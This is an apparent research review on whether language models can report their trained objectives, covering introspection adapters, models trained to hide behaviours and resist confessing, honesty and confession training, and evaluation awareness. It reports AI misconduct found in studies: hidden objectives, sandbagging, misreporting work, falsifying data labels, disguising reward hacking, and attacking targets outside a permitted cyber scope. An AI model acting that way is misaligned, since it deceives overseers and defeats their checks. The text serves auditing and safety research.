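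Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training on single answers. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its own answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reports about tendencies only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that a model computes its next answer while reading the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report an answer it already has. They suggest that a tendency, which is a rate across many situations, isn't already present at any one moment. They didn't look inside the models to test this.

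Training on reports sometimes generalizes more broadly. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, training on reports about some decision-makers improved reports about others, though all of the reports had the same form.

### Preferences that predict behaviour

Some studies have found that models' stated preferences predict their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar include among these *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Earlier studies had often told models how to act, which makes it hard to separate a model's own preferences from its ability to follow instructions. Slama and colleagues instead used models' preferences between entities to test whether preferences influence behaviour. They regard such influence as a possible precondition for a model to pursue misaligned goals.

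Blandfort and Pawar object that this study and similar ones lack a baseline that leaves out the model under test. One such baseline would predict each model's behaviour from another model's stated preferences. It might do well, because *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, reports that preferences were "generally pretty similar across models". If most models prefer to save more lives, one model's statement of that preference would help predict many models' choices.

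Failing this control would not undermine the purpose of Slama and colleagues, because a preference that all models share can still influence what each one does and could be just as dangerous as an unusual one. The control matters for the further claim that a model's statement reveals something specific to that model.

Other studies find that even consistent preferences may not carry over into behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices of the same kind, but the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives in the behavioural experiments. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated choices to predict how they would play the final round of several games, when there is nothing left to plan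 for. The most consistent difference between the predictions and the models' actual play was in how much money the model itself received.

How researchers ask about preferences may contribute to such mismatches. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that many evaluations force models to choose between two options, which makes it hard to isolate a genuine preference. Accurately predicting more choices of the same form is therefore weak evidence that a preference will guide behaviour elsewhere.

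### From rates of behaviour to trained objectives

When Blandfort and Pawar tested models' self-reports on the nine evaluations, they asked how often a model does something in particular conditions, not what training pushed it toward. They didn't plant an objective in any of these models. A model could correctly state that it was trained to be honest and still be unable to predict which kinds of pressure make it lie. It could also predict its lapses from general knowledge of AI systems without being able to state any objective.

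The models in these evaluations often behave alike, so general knowledge of how models behave can predict a model's answers well without any self-knowledge. Researchers can instead plant an objective that a model couldn't guess from general knowledge, such as the random weights that Plunkett and colleagues' models partly reported. The weak results on ordinary tendencies therefore don't contradict the successful reports of planted behaviour.

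The results are more relevant to released models, which share much of their training and may describe themselves similarly. A generic answer from such a model could state its trained objective correctly, but an auditor would learn little from it about how the model differs from others.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by training a tendency into a model and then using the same prediction test. For example, they could fine-tune a model to give in to users on law questions but stand firm on medical ones, then ask it how often it gives in on each subject. If its answers fitted its own behaviour much better than its generic answers did, the earlier null result would partly reflect that models had little to report. If not, the model would be unable to describe even a distinctive, recently trained tendency in this form.

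## Models trained to hide an objective, and methods that make them report it

In the failures described so far, it was often unclear whether the model lacked the information or withheld it, even though most of those models had not been trained to conceal anything. Researchers can better separate these explanations by giving models a known behaviour and measuring how often they report it before and after being trained to conceal it.

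### Models that stop confessing

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours from Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which an assistant called PRISM-4 behaved that way.

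The researchers then trained every model not to confess. They collected confessions with an automated questioner and had another model rewrite the answers without the admission. In the milder version of this training, the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger version also made the original confessions less likely. An answer counted as a confession only if it stated the actual behaviour in reply to a prompt on something else. Sheshadri and colleagues give these average confession rates:

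| How the models learned the behaviour | Before training against confession | After the stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that demonstrate it | about 9% | about 1% |
| Documents that describe it | about 51% | about 2% |

The models trained on documents clearly had information about their behaviour that they often didn't report. They confessed in response to about half of the prompts at first, and the later training didn't erase the information. An automated investigator that had them continue plain text outside the chat format identified the behaviour in 82.6% of its runs, even after the stronger training. But these models were trained on descriptions of their behaviour, as GPT-3 was on descriptions of Pangolin, so their confessions don't show that a model can work out its objective from examples.

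The models trained on demonstrations come closer to testing that, and they failed to confess on about 91% of prompts before anyone had trained them to conceal their behaviour. Training against confession can therefore explain only a small part of their failure to confess. They may not have known how they behaved, or they may have given the stock description of a helpful assistant instead. The 9% of prompts on which they did confess also needs to be compared with the rate of false confessions, because a model that nobody had trained to flatter might still admit to flattery.

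The stronger training uses confessions as examples of what not to write, which complicates later tests. If a method gets such a model to name its behaviour, the model might be drawing on those confessions instead of on anything it inferred from demonstrations.

### Finding a behaviour without a confession

An auditor can often discover a hidden behaviour without the model reporting it. In AuditBench, an investigator program built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model and then submits ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs, mostly on behaviours such as flattery that are visible in everyday answers.

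In one example, the model that praises Anthropic researchers was made to write the user's side of a conversation, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, so the model never had to state that it treats Anthropic staff differently. The investigator found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

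Success rates on AuditBench therefore measure auditing as a whole, not only self-report. They also don't show how many of the ten guesses allowed per run are wrong. If 59% of runs succeeded with one correct guess each, about 6% of all guesses would be correct. An auditor who didn't know the answer would still have to check the other guesses.

Steering a model toward honesty can make its hidden objective harder to find. When Sheshadri and colleagues added a steering vector meant to promote honesty, the models often reported misbehaviour they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

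### Training an adapter to draw out reports

Shenoy and colleagues tried to teach models to report their behaviours by giving them many worked examples. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model, each with its own adapter and a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They paired each copy with general questions about unusual behaviour and a correct first-person answer. For the spelling example, the answer was "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

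They then trained a single further adapter A, the introspection adapter, across all the copies. It minimises

L(A) = −E[log P(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)],

where x is a question, y is the correct answer for copy i, and E is the average over copies and questions. Training changes only A and leaves each Δᵢ fixed. Because the questions are general and the same A has to work for every copy, memorising one answer doesn't help. The adapter has to make the answer depend on what Δᵢ changed.

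A second stage discourages invented behaviours. The researchers set aside 10% of the behaviours, had the adapter describe the copies that show them, and used another model to score each description from 1 to 10. They paired descriptions y⁺ that scored at least 7 with descriptions y⁻ that scored at least two points lower, and they added pairs in which the true description competes with a description of an unrelated behaviour. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

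−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]),

where σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength, and r(y) is the log of how much more likely the adapter makes y than it did before this stage. The loss falls as the better description gains on the worse one. This stage improved reports on new behaviours of the kinds used in training and on AuditBench.

The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, and Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be closer to one point than six. Sheshadri's tool has models continue many pieces of plain text, which works best on models that learned from documents.

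The adapter's own reports were correct at least once for 50 of the 56 models. The marking was lenient, since a report could name the right kind of behaviour, get the details wrong and still count as correct. For example, "I have issues with response length" would count for a model that writes overly long answers. When the researchers added yes-or-no questions to the training, an adapter could also judge with over 90% accuracy whether a given behaviour was the model's own, which is easier than naming it.

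Reports also transferred less well to unfamiliar behaviours. For the smaller Qwen3-14B, training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised the rate of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours from those categories. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

### Sixteen habits and no objective

AuditBench mostly tests separate behaviours. The model from the first section that was trained to exploit reward-model biases is a better test of objective awareness, because its many habits serve one aim. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this model in March 2025. Shenoy and colleagues tested an open replication built on Llama 3.3 70B. The replication's training combined invented documents, demonstrations, and preference training against disclosure.

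In its answers to 100 general questions, the model reported 2 of its 52 habits without the introspection adapter and 16 with it. Training had directly taught 15 of those 16, and the model had picked up the other by generalising. It never reported the objective behind these habits, which was to raise its reward-model score.

Sixteen reported habits are substantial evidence that the model has behavioural self-awareness with the adapter's help, but an auditor would have to infer their common aim. People can do this kind of work, since three of the four human teams that audited the original model with various tools found its hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

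The adapter's training may explain the omission. Each example answer named one behaviour, never an aim that several behaviours served, so the adapter was never trained to report one. Training the model not to disclose its objective may also have suppressed the objective more strongly than the habits. Or the model may have learned the habits without representing what they were for.

A better-matched adapter would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train models on groups of habits that each serve one aim, then train the adapter to state that aim. If the adapter named the aims of new models but still failed to name the aim of the reward-model organism, concealment or a missing representation would be more likely than lack of practice.

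### Where the adapter invents a behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, including the three that misbehaved beyond their training examples. They asked the same 100 general questions as before and counted a question as a success if any of its five answers described the target behaviour.

| What the model learned | Questions with a correct report |
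|---|---|
| To insert French phrases into English replies | 1.00 |
| To format replies as a computer terminal session | 1.00 |
| To put poison in fish recipes | 0.37 |
| To answer with ordinary human-written text (control) | 0.36 |
| To name former German cities | 0.33 |
| To give wrong answers to trivia | 0.08 |
| To phrase word counts as requests for cooperation | near 0 |
| To reply entirely in French | 0.00 |

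Inserting French phrases and replying in French are similar behaviours, yet their scores are at opposite ends of the range, possibly because the adapter was trained on one of them. When Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default split of the adapter's training data, both behaviours with perfect scores were in the training portion. They couldn't confirm that the released adapter used this split. If it did, the two scores of 1.00 measure how well the adapter recalls behaviours from its training, and the lower scores are a better guide to how it performs on new ones.

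The result also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński used a higher-rank adapter and different settings to retrain the model that inserts French phrases, and its score fell from 1.00 to 0.10. An auditor may not know which settings a model's developer used.

Where the introspection adapter failed completely, more than 95% of its answers confidently named a behaviour that the model didn't have. Across all eight versions, 59% of answers did so. Shenoy and colleagues report the same weakness. It was most pronounced when they applied the adapter to the base model, where the answers often named behaviours from the adapter's training set.

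Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore train a new adapter for each model they audit, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They first compute a behaviour direction v at several layers,

v = (average activation on training prompts) − (average activation on ordinary prompts),

measured just before the model begins its answer. They then train the adapter on general questions about the model's behaviour with the loss

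L = L_text + L_behaviour + 10 L_description.

The first term keeps the answers fluent. The second pushes h, the activation while the model answers, toward v until their cosine similarity reaches 0.2. It is the average over layers of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)). The third keeps the model describing the behaviour in English instead of performing it. When the researchers removed the first term for the model that had learned to switch to French, it performed the behaviour, giving 498 of its 500 answers in French.

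On the same eight versions, the new adapter averaged 0.66 and stayed above 0.10 on each, while the introspection adapter averaged 0.39. The share of answers naming a false behaviour fell from 59% to 29%. Human raters found a smaller improvement: the introspection adapter invented behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as the new one. Counting the best of five answers also inflates scores. In one run, the adapter succeeded on 53% of questions by this measure, although only 16.6% of its individual answers were correct.

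The method can be used in fewer cases than the introspection adapter, because the auditor needs the fine-tuning data. The auditor could also read those data directly, so the reports are most valuable when they go beyond what the examples show. For the model trained on wrong trivia, an automated judge classed 420 of 500 answers as correct descriptions of a general tendency, such as "I tend to say things that are not true." Human raters agreed with only about 30% of such labels across the behaviours they checked, but the introspection adapter produced no such reports for that model.

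### Whose knowledge the report contains

An adapter may reveal something the model knows, or it may itself translate the model's weights into words. The difference is essential to claims about objective awareness, which concern the model's own ability, but it may not matter to an auditor.

As a control, Kutsyk and Zieliński randomly rotated the behaviour direction for the model that switches to French, using the same rotation at every layer. This preserved the directions' lengths and the angles between layers, but the new directions were unrelated to the behaviour. Training with them produced no correct reports in 500 answers, compared with 16.6% for the real direction and 4.8% for training without any push toward the behaviour.

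The control rules out the possibility that any strong push makes a model disclose what it has learned. It doesn't show that the model supplied the content of its report, because the researchers had already extracted that content from its activations and trained the adapter to reinstate it. A direction associated with French might make a model talk about French even if the model has no knowledge of its own habits. The control also covers only one behaviour and one random rotation.

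Kutsyk and Zieliński also take changes during training as a sign that the adapter reflects the model's internal state and doesn't just repeat the dataset. Reports were correct on at most 8% of questions while the model was still learning to switch to French, and on more than 50% once it switched reliably. But the researchers computed a new behaviour direction at each stage, and a direction taken before the model had learned the behaviour would contain little about French, so the same pattern would appear if the direction supplied the answer.

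Swapping directions between models would be a more decisive test. Researchers could use the direction from the model that replies in French to train an adapter for the model that gives wrong answers. If that model then claimed to reply in French, the report would come from the direction. If it described its wrong answers, the report would come from what the model had learned.

The introspection adapter provides better evidence that the knowledge is in the model, because it isn't given a direction taken from the model under audit. Shenoy and colleagues found that even a single fixed vector, added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, made correct reports 2.38 times as common. The vector is the same for every model, so it can't contain each model's answer. The answer must already be in the fine-tuned model, in a form that its later layers can use to produce a report.

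They also tested whether the adapter merely detects how a fine-tuned model differs from its base model. They took two AuditBench models that never reported their hidden behaviour and used each as the base for training a new adapter, without teaching the adapter to report that behaviour. The models then reported it in 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Detecting a difference can't explain the 8–10%, because the behaviour was present throughout the adapter's training.

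Other results suggest that the adapter succeeds partly through learned translation. Its scores depend on the settings used to train the audited model, and it tends to describe new behaviours in terms of familiar ones. Shenoy and colleagues interpret their adapter as drawing out an ability the model already has, but they don't claim it produces introspection in the strict sense of privileged access.

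Auditors can also examine a model's weights without asking it anything. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that isolates the hidden behaviour by keeping only the strongest direction of the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. The method substantially improved on earlier results for AuditBench models trained on documents. This result shows that information about a behaviour is concentrated in the weights, but a model could contain this information without being able to report it.

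### Admitting what the model can already read

Training a model to be honest might be enough to make it report an objective that it knows but withholds. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them the user then asked whether the answer was true and the model replied truthfully.

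The researchers then gave the model tasks with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it secret. In one, a user asked for travel arrangements, and the hidden objective was to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. After the task, the researchers questioned the model. They measured detection with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where the precision P is the share of admissions that are true and the recall R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to having. The score was 0.98 after the honesty training and 0 without it. Models with no hidden objective falsely claimed one in at most 1% of cases.

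The researchers also divided each objective into three details and counted those that appeared in at least five of ten repeated interrogations. The trained model revealed 28–100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original GPT-4.1 revealed none. In three of the four tasks, giving the trained model an innocent cover story made no difference.

These figures measure willingness to disclose, because the hidden objective was written in the prompt, where the model could read it while answering. Stating the objective required no knowledge of the model's training, so it isn't objective awareness by the definition used here. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to trained objectives, and that a model might pursue one without being able to put it into words.

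A further experiment supports this limit. It used hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to say what it believed about those answers preserved much of the effect on hidden objectives, while training it to say what was true about them mostly removed the effect. The training therefore seems to generalise as a habit of reporting one's own beliefs, which can't help a model that has no belief about its objective.

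Some of the effect may also come from the model following its system prompt less often. The system prompt, where developers give a model its instructions, told it to keep the objective secret. After the honesty training, the model followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

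OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, a confession, in which it reports whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions and where it cut corners. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so a model that cheats can keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting the cheating. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line (quoted in Willison, 2026).

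eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that, averaged over OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess about 4.4% of the time. If this is a share of all answers, the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

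*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* notes that the confession covers the model's most recent response. The model can compare that response with its instructions, but it can't reread its training. A model trained to score well with a reward model could truthfully admit that it had padded an answer without being able to say why it pads so many. Confessions could still help reveal trained objectives if combined with a method that improves what the model knows about them. One experiment would be to train a lottery model to gamble, teach it to conceal this, and then give it the honesty training. If it then reported its gambling as often as it did before it learned to conceal it, the concealment would have been only a matter of its willingness to report.

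### How much one admission is worth

The two sandbagging models from the first section show how false reports limit an auditor. A team at the UK AI Security Institute trained them, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably in the original study. With an introspection adapter, they reported sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, while AuditBench models that misbehave in other ways falsely reported it in 15.8%.

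The value of one such claim follows from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after the claim = odds before × (0.330 / 0.158) ≈ odds before × 2.1.

If one model in ten is a sandbagger, the claim raises the odds that the model is one from 0.11 to 0.23, which gives the probability of about 19% stated earlier.

Asking more questions seems to solve the problem. Suppose 33 of 100 answers claim sandbagging. Each claim multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 2.1, and each of the other 67 answers multiplies them by 0.670/0.842, or about 0.8. If the answers were independent, the probability of sandbagging would rise from 10% to about 99.9%.

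Answers about one model aren't independent evidence, because the same weights and the same adapter produce them all. If something harmless in a model makes the adapter report sandbagging a third of the time, about 33 of 100 answers will be false. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests, an adapter could repeat false reports in more than 95% of its answers about a model. Asking more questions gives a more precise estimate of how often the adapter reports sandbagging for that model, but it doesn't show how many models that don't sandbag have an equally high rate.

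The share of non-sandbagging models that also claim to sandbag matters more than the number of answers. Suppose half of all sandbaggers claim sandbagging in at least a third of their answers. If one in ten other models also does, seeing that rate multiplies the odds that a model is a sandbagger by five, which raises a 10% probability to 36%. If only one in a hundred does, the probability rises from 10% to 85%.

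Shenoy and colleagues had only two sandbaggers and no harmless models built on the same base, so they couldn't estimate these shares well. They also note that the two models may resemble the sandbaggers in the adapter's training set in some way unrelated to sandbagging, such as how they were trained. A typical answer also got the details wrong. It said that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user included a password, which matched the adapter's training examples rather than the models' actual behaviour. The claim of deliberate underperformance was correct, but an auditor who tested only current events and passwords could have concluded that it was false.

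## What released models say about their training

Researchers can check a released model's predictions of its own behaviour, which tend to be weak. They can rarely check its claims about what its developer trained it to do, because developers usually publish only an outline of the training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is typical. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. In a few short passages on training, OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach Astra to reason before answering, gave it worked examples of the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. The passages don't list the individual rewards or how much each one counted.

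Suppose someone asks Astra what OpenAI trained it to do, and it answers, "To follow the Model Spec and not to cheat." This matches the card, but anyone who had read OpenAI's website could have guessed it. If Astra answered that its training had favoured long and confident replies, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether this was true. So the answers outsiders can check are mostly the ones that reveal least about the model's self-knowledge.

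When training has many objectives, a model's description of them can also be accurate but incomplete. If it correctly named three of 100 distinct objectives, it would leave out the other 97.

### Answers that training has shaped

Training also affects how models talk about themselves, so a model asked about its goals may repeat a stock answer. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) compared the self-descriptions of 115 models from more than 25 providers, using about 40 conversations per model. Each conversation began with a question about what writing prompt the model would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then responded to that prompt, described the quality of its thinking during the response, and rated it on 16 scales. Another model judged whether the tested model denied having preferences or experiences in its first and last answers.

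| Model | Denials at the first question | Denials in the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 family (Alibaba) | 82–95% | 82–95% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 5% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 50% |
| Llama family (Meta), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | near 0% | near 0% |

The answers varied by developer and by question. GPT-5.1 gave a denial in about 2 of 40 conversations at first, and in about 34 by the end. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge gave the same label to flat denials and to answers that called the question uncertain.

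DeTure attributes the pattern to company policy because models from the same company tend to answer alike, but has no training records to confirm this. A model could also have learned its denials from web text about AI, or from another company's chatbot if its developer trained it on that chatbot's answers. Since these would also be effects of training, the study provides stronger support for the claim that training shapes how models describe themselves than for the claim that companies intended these answers.

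The same problem affects answers about goals. A developer that rewarded helpful behaviour probably also rewarded the sentence "I aim to be helpful", so an outsider can't tell whether the model's answer comes from the behaviour or from practice at giving that answer.

DeTure proposes fine-tuning models to deny experience, or to stop denying it, and testing whether their other self-reports change. The lottery task would suit this test. Researchers could train a model to gamble, train a copy of it to deny having preferences, and ask both models what their fine-tuning favoured. If the copy still gambled but no longer answered "risk-seeking", released models could also have objective awareness that they don't report because of how they were trained to describe themselves.

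### What developers test before release

The alignment and monitorability sections of the Astra card report no interviews about the model's aims, no comparison of its stated aims with its observed ones, and no test of whether it admits to reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring).

They do report whether Astra describes its work honestly. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke dishonesty, Astra misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for example by claiming to have run checks that it hadn't. When a task called for a search tool that was unavailable, Astra failed to mention this about a tenth as often as Sol. Like trained confessions, these tests concern work that the model can reread, not its training.

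Astra's answers weren't always reliable, even about its recent work. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. The card doesn't report how often this happened, but these cases show that a model can misreport an action that is still in its context.

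The closest evidence on whether models admit to reward hacking comes from Astra's written reasoning during a set of impossible coding tasks. Astra often framed its workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. A test of admission would also involve asking the model afterwards whether it had solved the task as intended.

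OpenAI also measures "metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Metagaming increased slightly over Astra's training, though the amount varied between datasets. It is relevant to objective awareness because a model that reasons about a grader has some idea of what training rewards.

The card reports how often this reasoning appears, but not whether the model is right about the grader. OpenAI has the graders, so it could check by asking Astra what a grader would reward on new tasks and comparing the answers with the actual scoring rules. It could also put the same questions to a version from before reinforcement learning. If Astra was more accurate than that version on rules that the task didn't reveal, it probably learned them from its rewards.

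A model can also correctly state a rule that it doesn't follow. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation and examined a subset of runs in which it was more likely to go outside the permitted scope. Astra considered the scope in its reasoning in all of these runs, yet still often attacked targets outside it. The Institute is investigating whether Astra suspected that the targets were simulated. Either way, Astra's ability to state the limit was not enough to predict whether it would stay within it.

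Anthropic has come closer to comparing self-report with behaviour, though for mood rather than aims. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model rated its own sentiment in automated interviews among the highest of any model it had evaluated. The model's apparent mood in training, deployment and behavioural audits was neutral to mildly positive. The ratings and the observations don't share a scale, so the difference doesn't show that the model overstates its mood. But a developer could test aims the same way, by asking a model whether it puts speed or caution first and then counting how often it favours each in real tasks.

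Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which covers a later model, calls an automated behavioural audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test. The audit runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 scored better than any model so far. Good behaviour in these scenarios matters for safety, but a model can behave well without being able to say what its training rewarded.

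Anthropic also examines how Opus 5.5 perceives its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. A model trained on this document can describe its intended objective from memory. Its answers would be better evidence of objective awareness if they described something that training rewarded but the constitution left out.

The setting of an interview can also affect a model's answers. The blogger thezvi warns in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that what models say about their inner states depends heavily on the circumstances, and that Anthropic may put too much weight on conversations that are obviously welfare assessments. Interviewers could test for this effect by asking the same questions during ordinary work.

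### When a model doesn't say what it represents

A model's silence is also hard to interpret. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that the model sometimes internally represented that it was being evaluated without saying so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

Their method uses a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation h from one layer and writes a description z in ordinary language. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. After a first stage of practice on text summaries, training reduces the average error

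‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description therefore earns a higher reward when it preserves more of the information in the activation. The trained autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers couldn't check these descriptions against a correct answer, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Instead, they tested whether the descriptions changed as expected. Evaluation awareness appeared more often in transcripts of tests than in transcripts of real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

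These checks don't rule out the possibility that the verbaliser, which is itself derived from Claude, might work out that a text looks like a test even if the original model had not. A more realistic text would make that inference less likely too. The verbaliser's descriptions can also contain invented details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The researchers therefore trust recurring themes more than details, and corroborated their audit findings with independent methods.

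If the finding is right, a model's failure to mention something is poor evidence that it lacks the information. But Opus 4.6 had not volunteered its suspicion, which is different from failing to report it when asked. Researchers could ask the model whether it thinks it is in a test, both in cases where the autoencoder detects evaluation awareness and in cases where it doesn't. If the model said yes much more often in the first set of cases, it could probably report the information and just hadn't been asked.

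A model's suspicion about the current conversation is also different from knowledge of its trained objective. The autoencoder provided evidence closer to such knowledge in an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, where it found unwritten reasoning about grading in transcripts from training. A model that represents what a grader rewards during training may retain some of that information afterwards, but it might not be able to use it to describe its objective in general terms.

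Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to automated auditors investigating the misaligned model that Marks and colleagues had built. Those auditors were better at finding the root cause of its misalignment than auditors using other methods, and could find it without the model's training data. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never got their replication of that model to state its aim. But the auditors may have inferred the aim from many separate clues, so their success doesn't prove that the model represented it as an aim.

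In a simulation of Astra's use inside OpenAI, its written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure includes awareness that the models didn't write down, and written reasoning can't show how much of that there was. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique, similarly argues that Anthropic's assessment of an earlier Claude model underestimates evaluation awareness.

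The problem may be growing, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol can solve ones that take people about 4 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems before.

### Building a reference answer

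Developers can sometimes work out what a model learned in training without asking the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. They could then have checked the model's own explanation of the habit against these data.

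Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, offer a more systematic method for models trained by reward. Their system, Obj-Disco, examines how a model's answers change across checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. It then looks for a short list of objectives in ordinary language that together predict the reward:

R(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, rₖ(x, y)).

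Here R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and each r is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer meets one objective, such as being concise. C combines these scores into a prediction, for example as a weighted sum. The user chooses the number of objectives, k.

Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time. If an answer earned a reward of 0.9 but a list containing only "concise" predicts 0.5, the list leaves 0.4 unexplained. The system picks prompts with large unexplained rewards and shows another model how the answers to them changed between checkpoints. That model proposes further objectives, such as "explains its logic", and the system selects the one that most reduces the prediction error. It keeps the objective only if other models can score it consistently from its description and the scores follow a predictable trend over training.

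Chen and colleagues report that, in tests with known objectives, the recovered lists captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. The method achieved similar accuracy with popular open reward models, whose objectives nobody had written down. In a case study on safety training, it also found a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts, an objective that the developers would not have wanted and that other methods rarely detected.

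Such a list describes what training rewarded, which is what a test of objective awareness needs. It doesn't describe which goal the model learned. Different descriptions may predict the reward equally well, so if the list includes "detailed" and the model answers "thorough", a grader would have to check whether the two words predict different scores before marking the answer wrong.

To compare the recovered objectives with the model's self-report, researchers could mix them with equally plausible decoys and ask the model which ones its training had favoured. They should ask the same questions of the earliest checkpoint and a copy trained with a different reward. These controls would show how many objectives a model can pick out by guessing or by describing a typical assistant.

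The growing willingness to discuss illegal acts would be an especially good test, because an assistant giving a stock self-description will probably claim to be cautious about them. If the trained model instead reported that training had made it more permissive, and the controls did not, neither guessing nor a stock self-description would easily explain its answer.

Chen and colleagues describe checks against reward scores and human judgements, but none against the trained model's own account. It is unclear whether anyone has made that comparison for a released model. Plunkett and colleagues made a similar one, but only for weights they had trained into the model.

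Obj-Disco needs the reward signal and a series of checkpoints, which most developers keep private. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore run the comparison on their own models more easily than anyone else. Outsiders could start with OLMo, since the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and many intermediate checkpoints. OLMo-2 would also be a demanding case, because its denial rates in DeTure's study were among the highest, at 82–87%.

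## Whether larger models report their objectives more reliably

Researchers have often tested self-report on models small by current standards, so how far their results apply to the largest released models depends on how the ability changes with size. Size usually means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A fair comparison uses the same objective, training and questions at every size. It also requires checking that every model has learned the objective equally well, because a model that has barely learned an objective, such as gambling, has little to report.

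### The same preferences at five sizes

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) comes closest to testing whether larger models report their objectives more reliably. It repeated the experiment with randomly drawn weights on five sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model learned from the choices of 100 fictitious characters through a rank-8 adapter on every layer, and none was trained on reports.

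For each character, the researchers compared the intended weights p, the weights p̂ that they estimated from the model's choices, and the weights p̃ that the model reported:

decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃).

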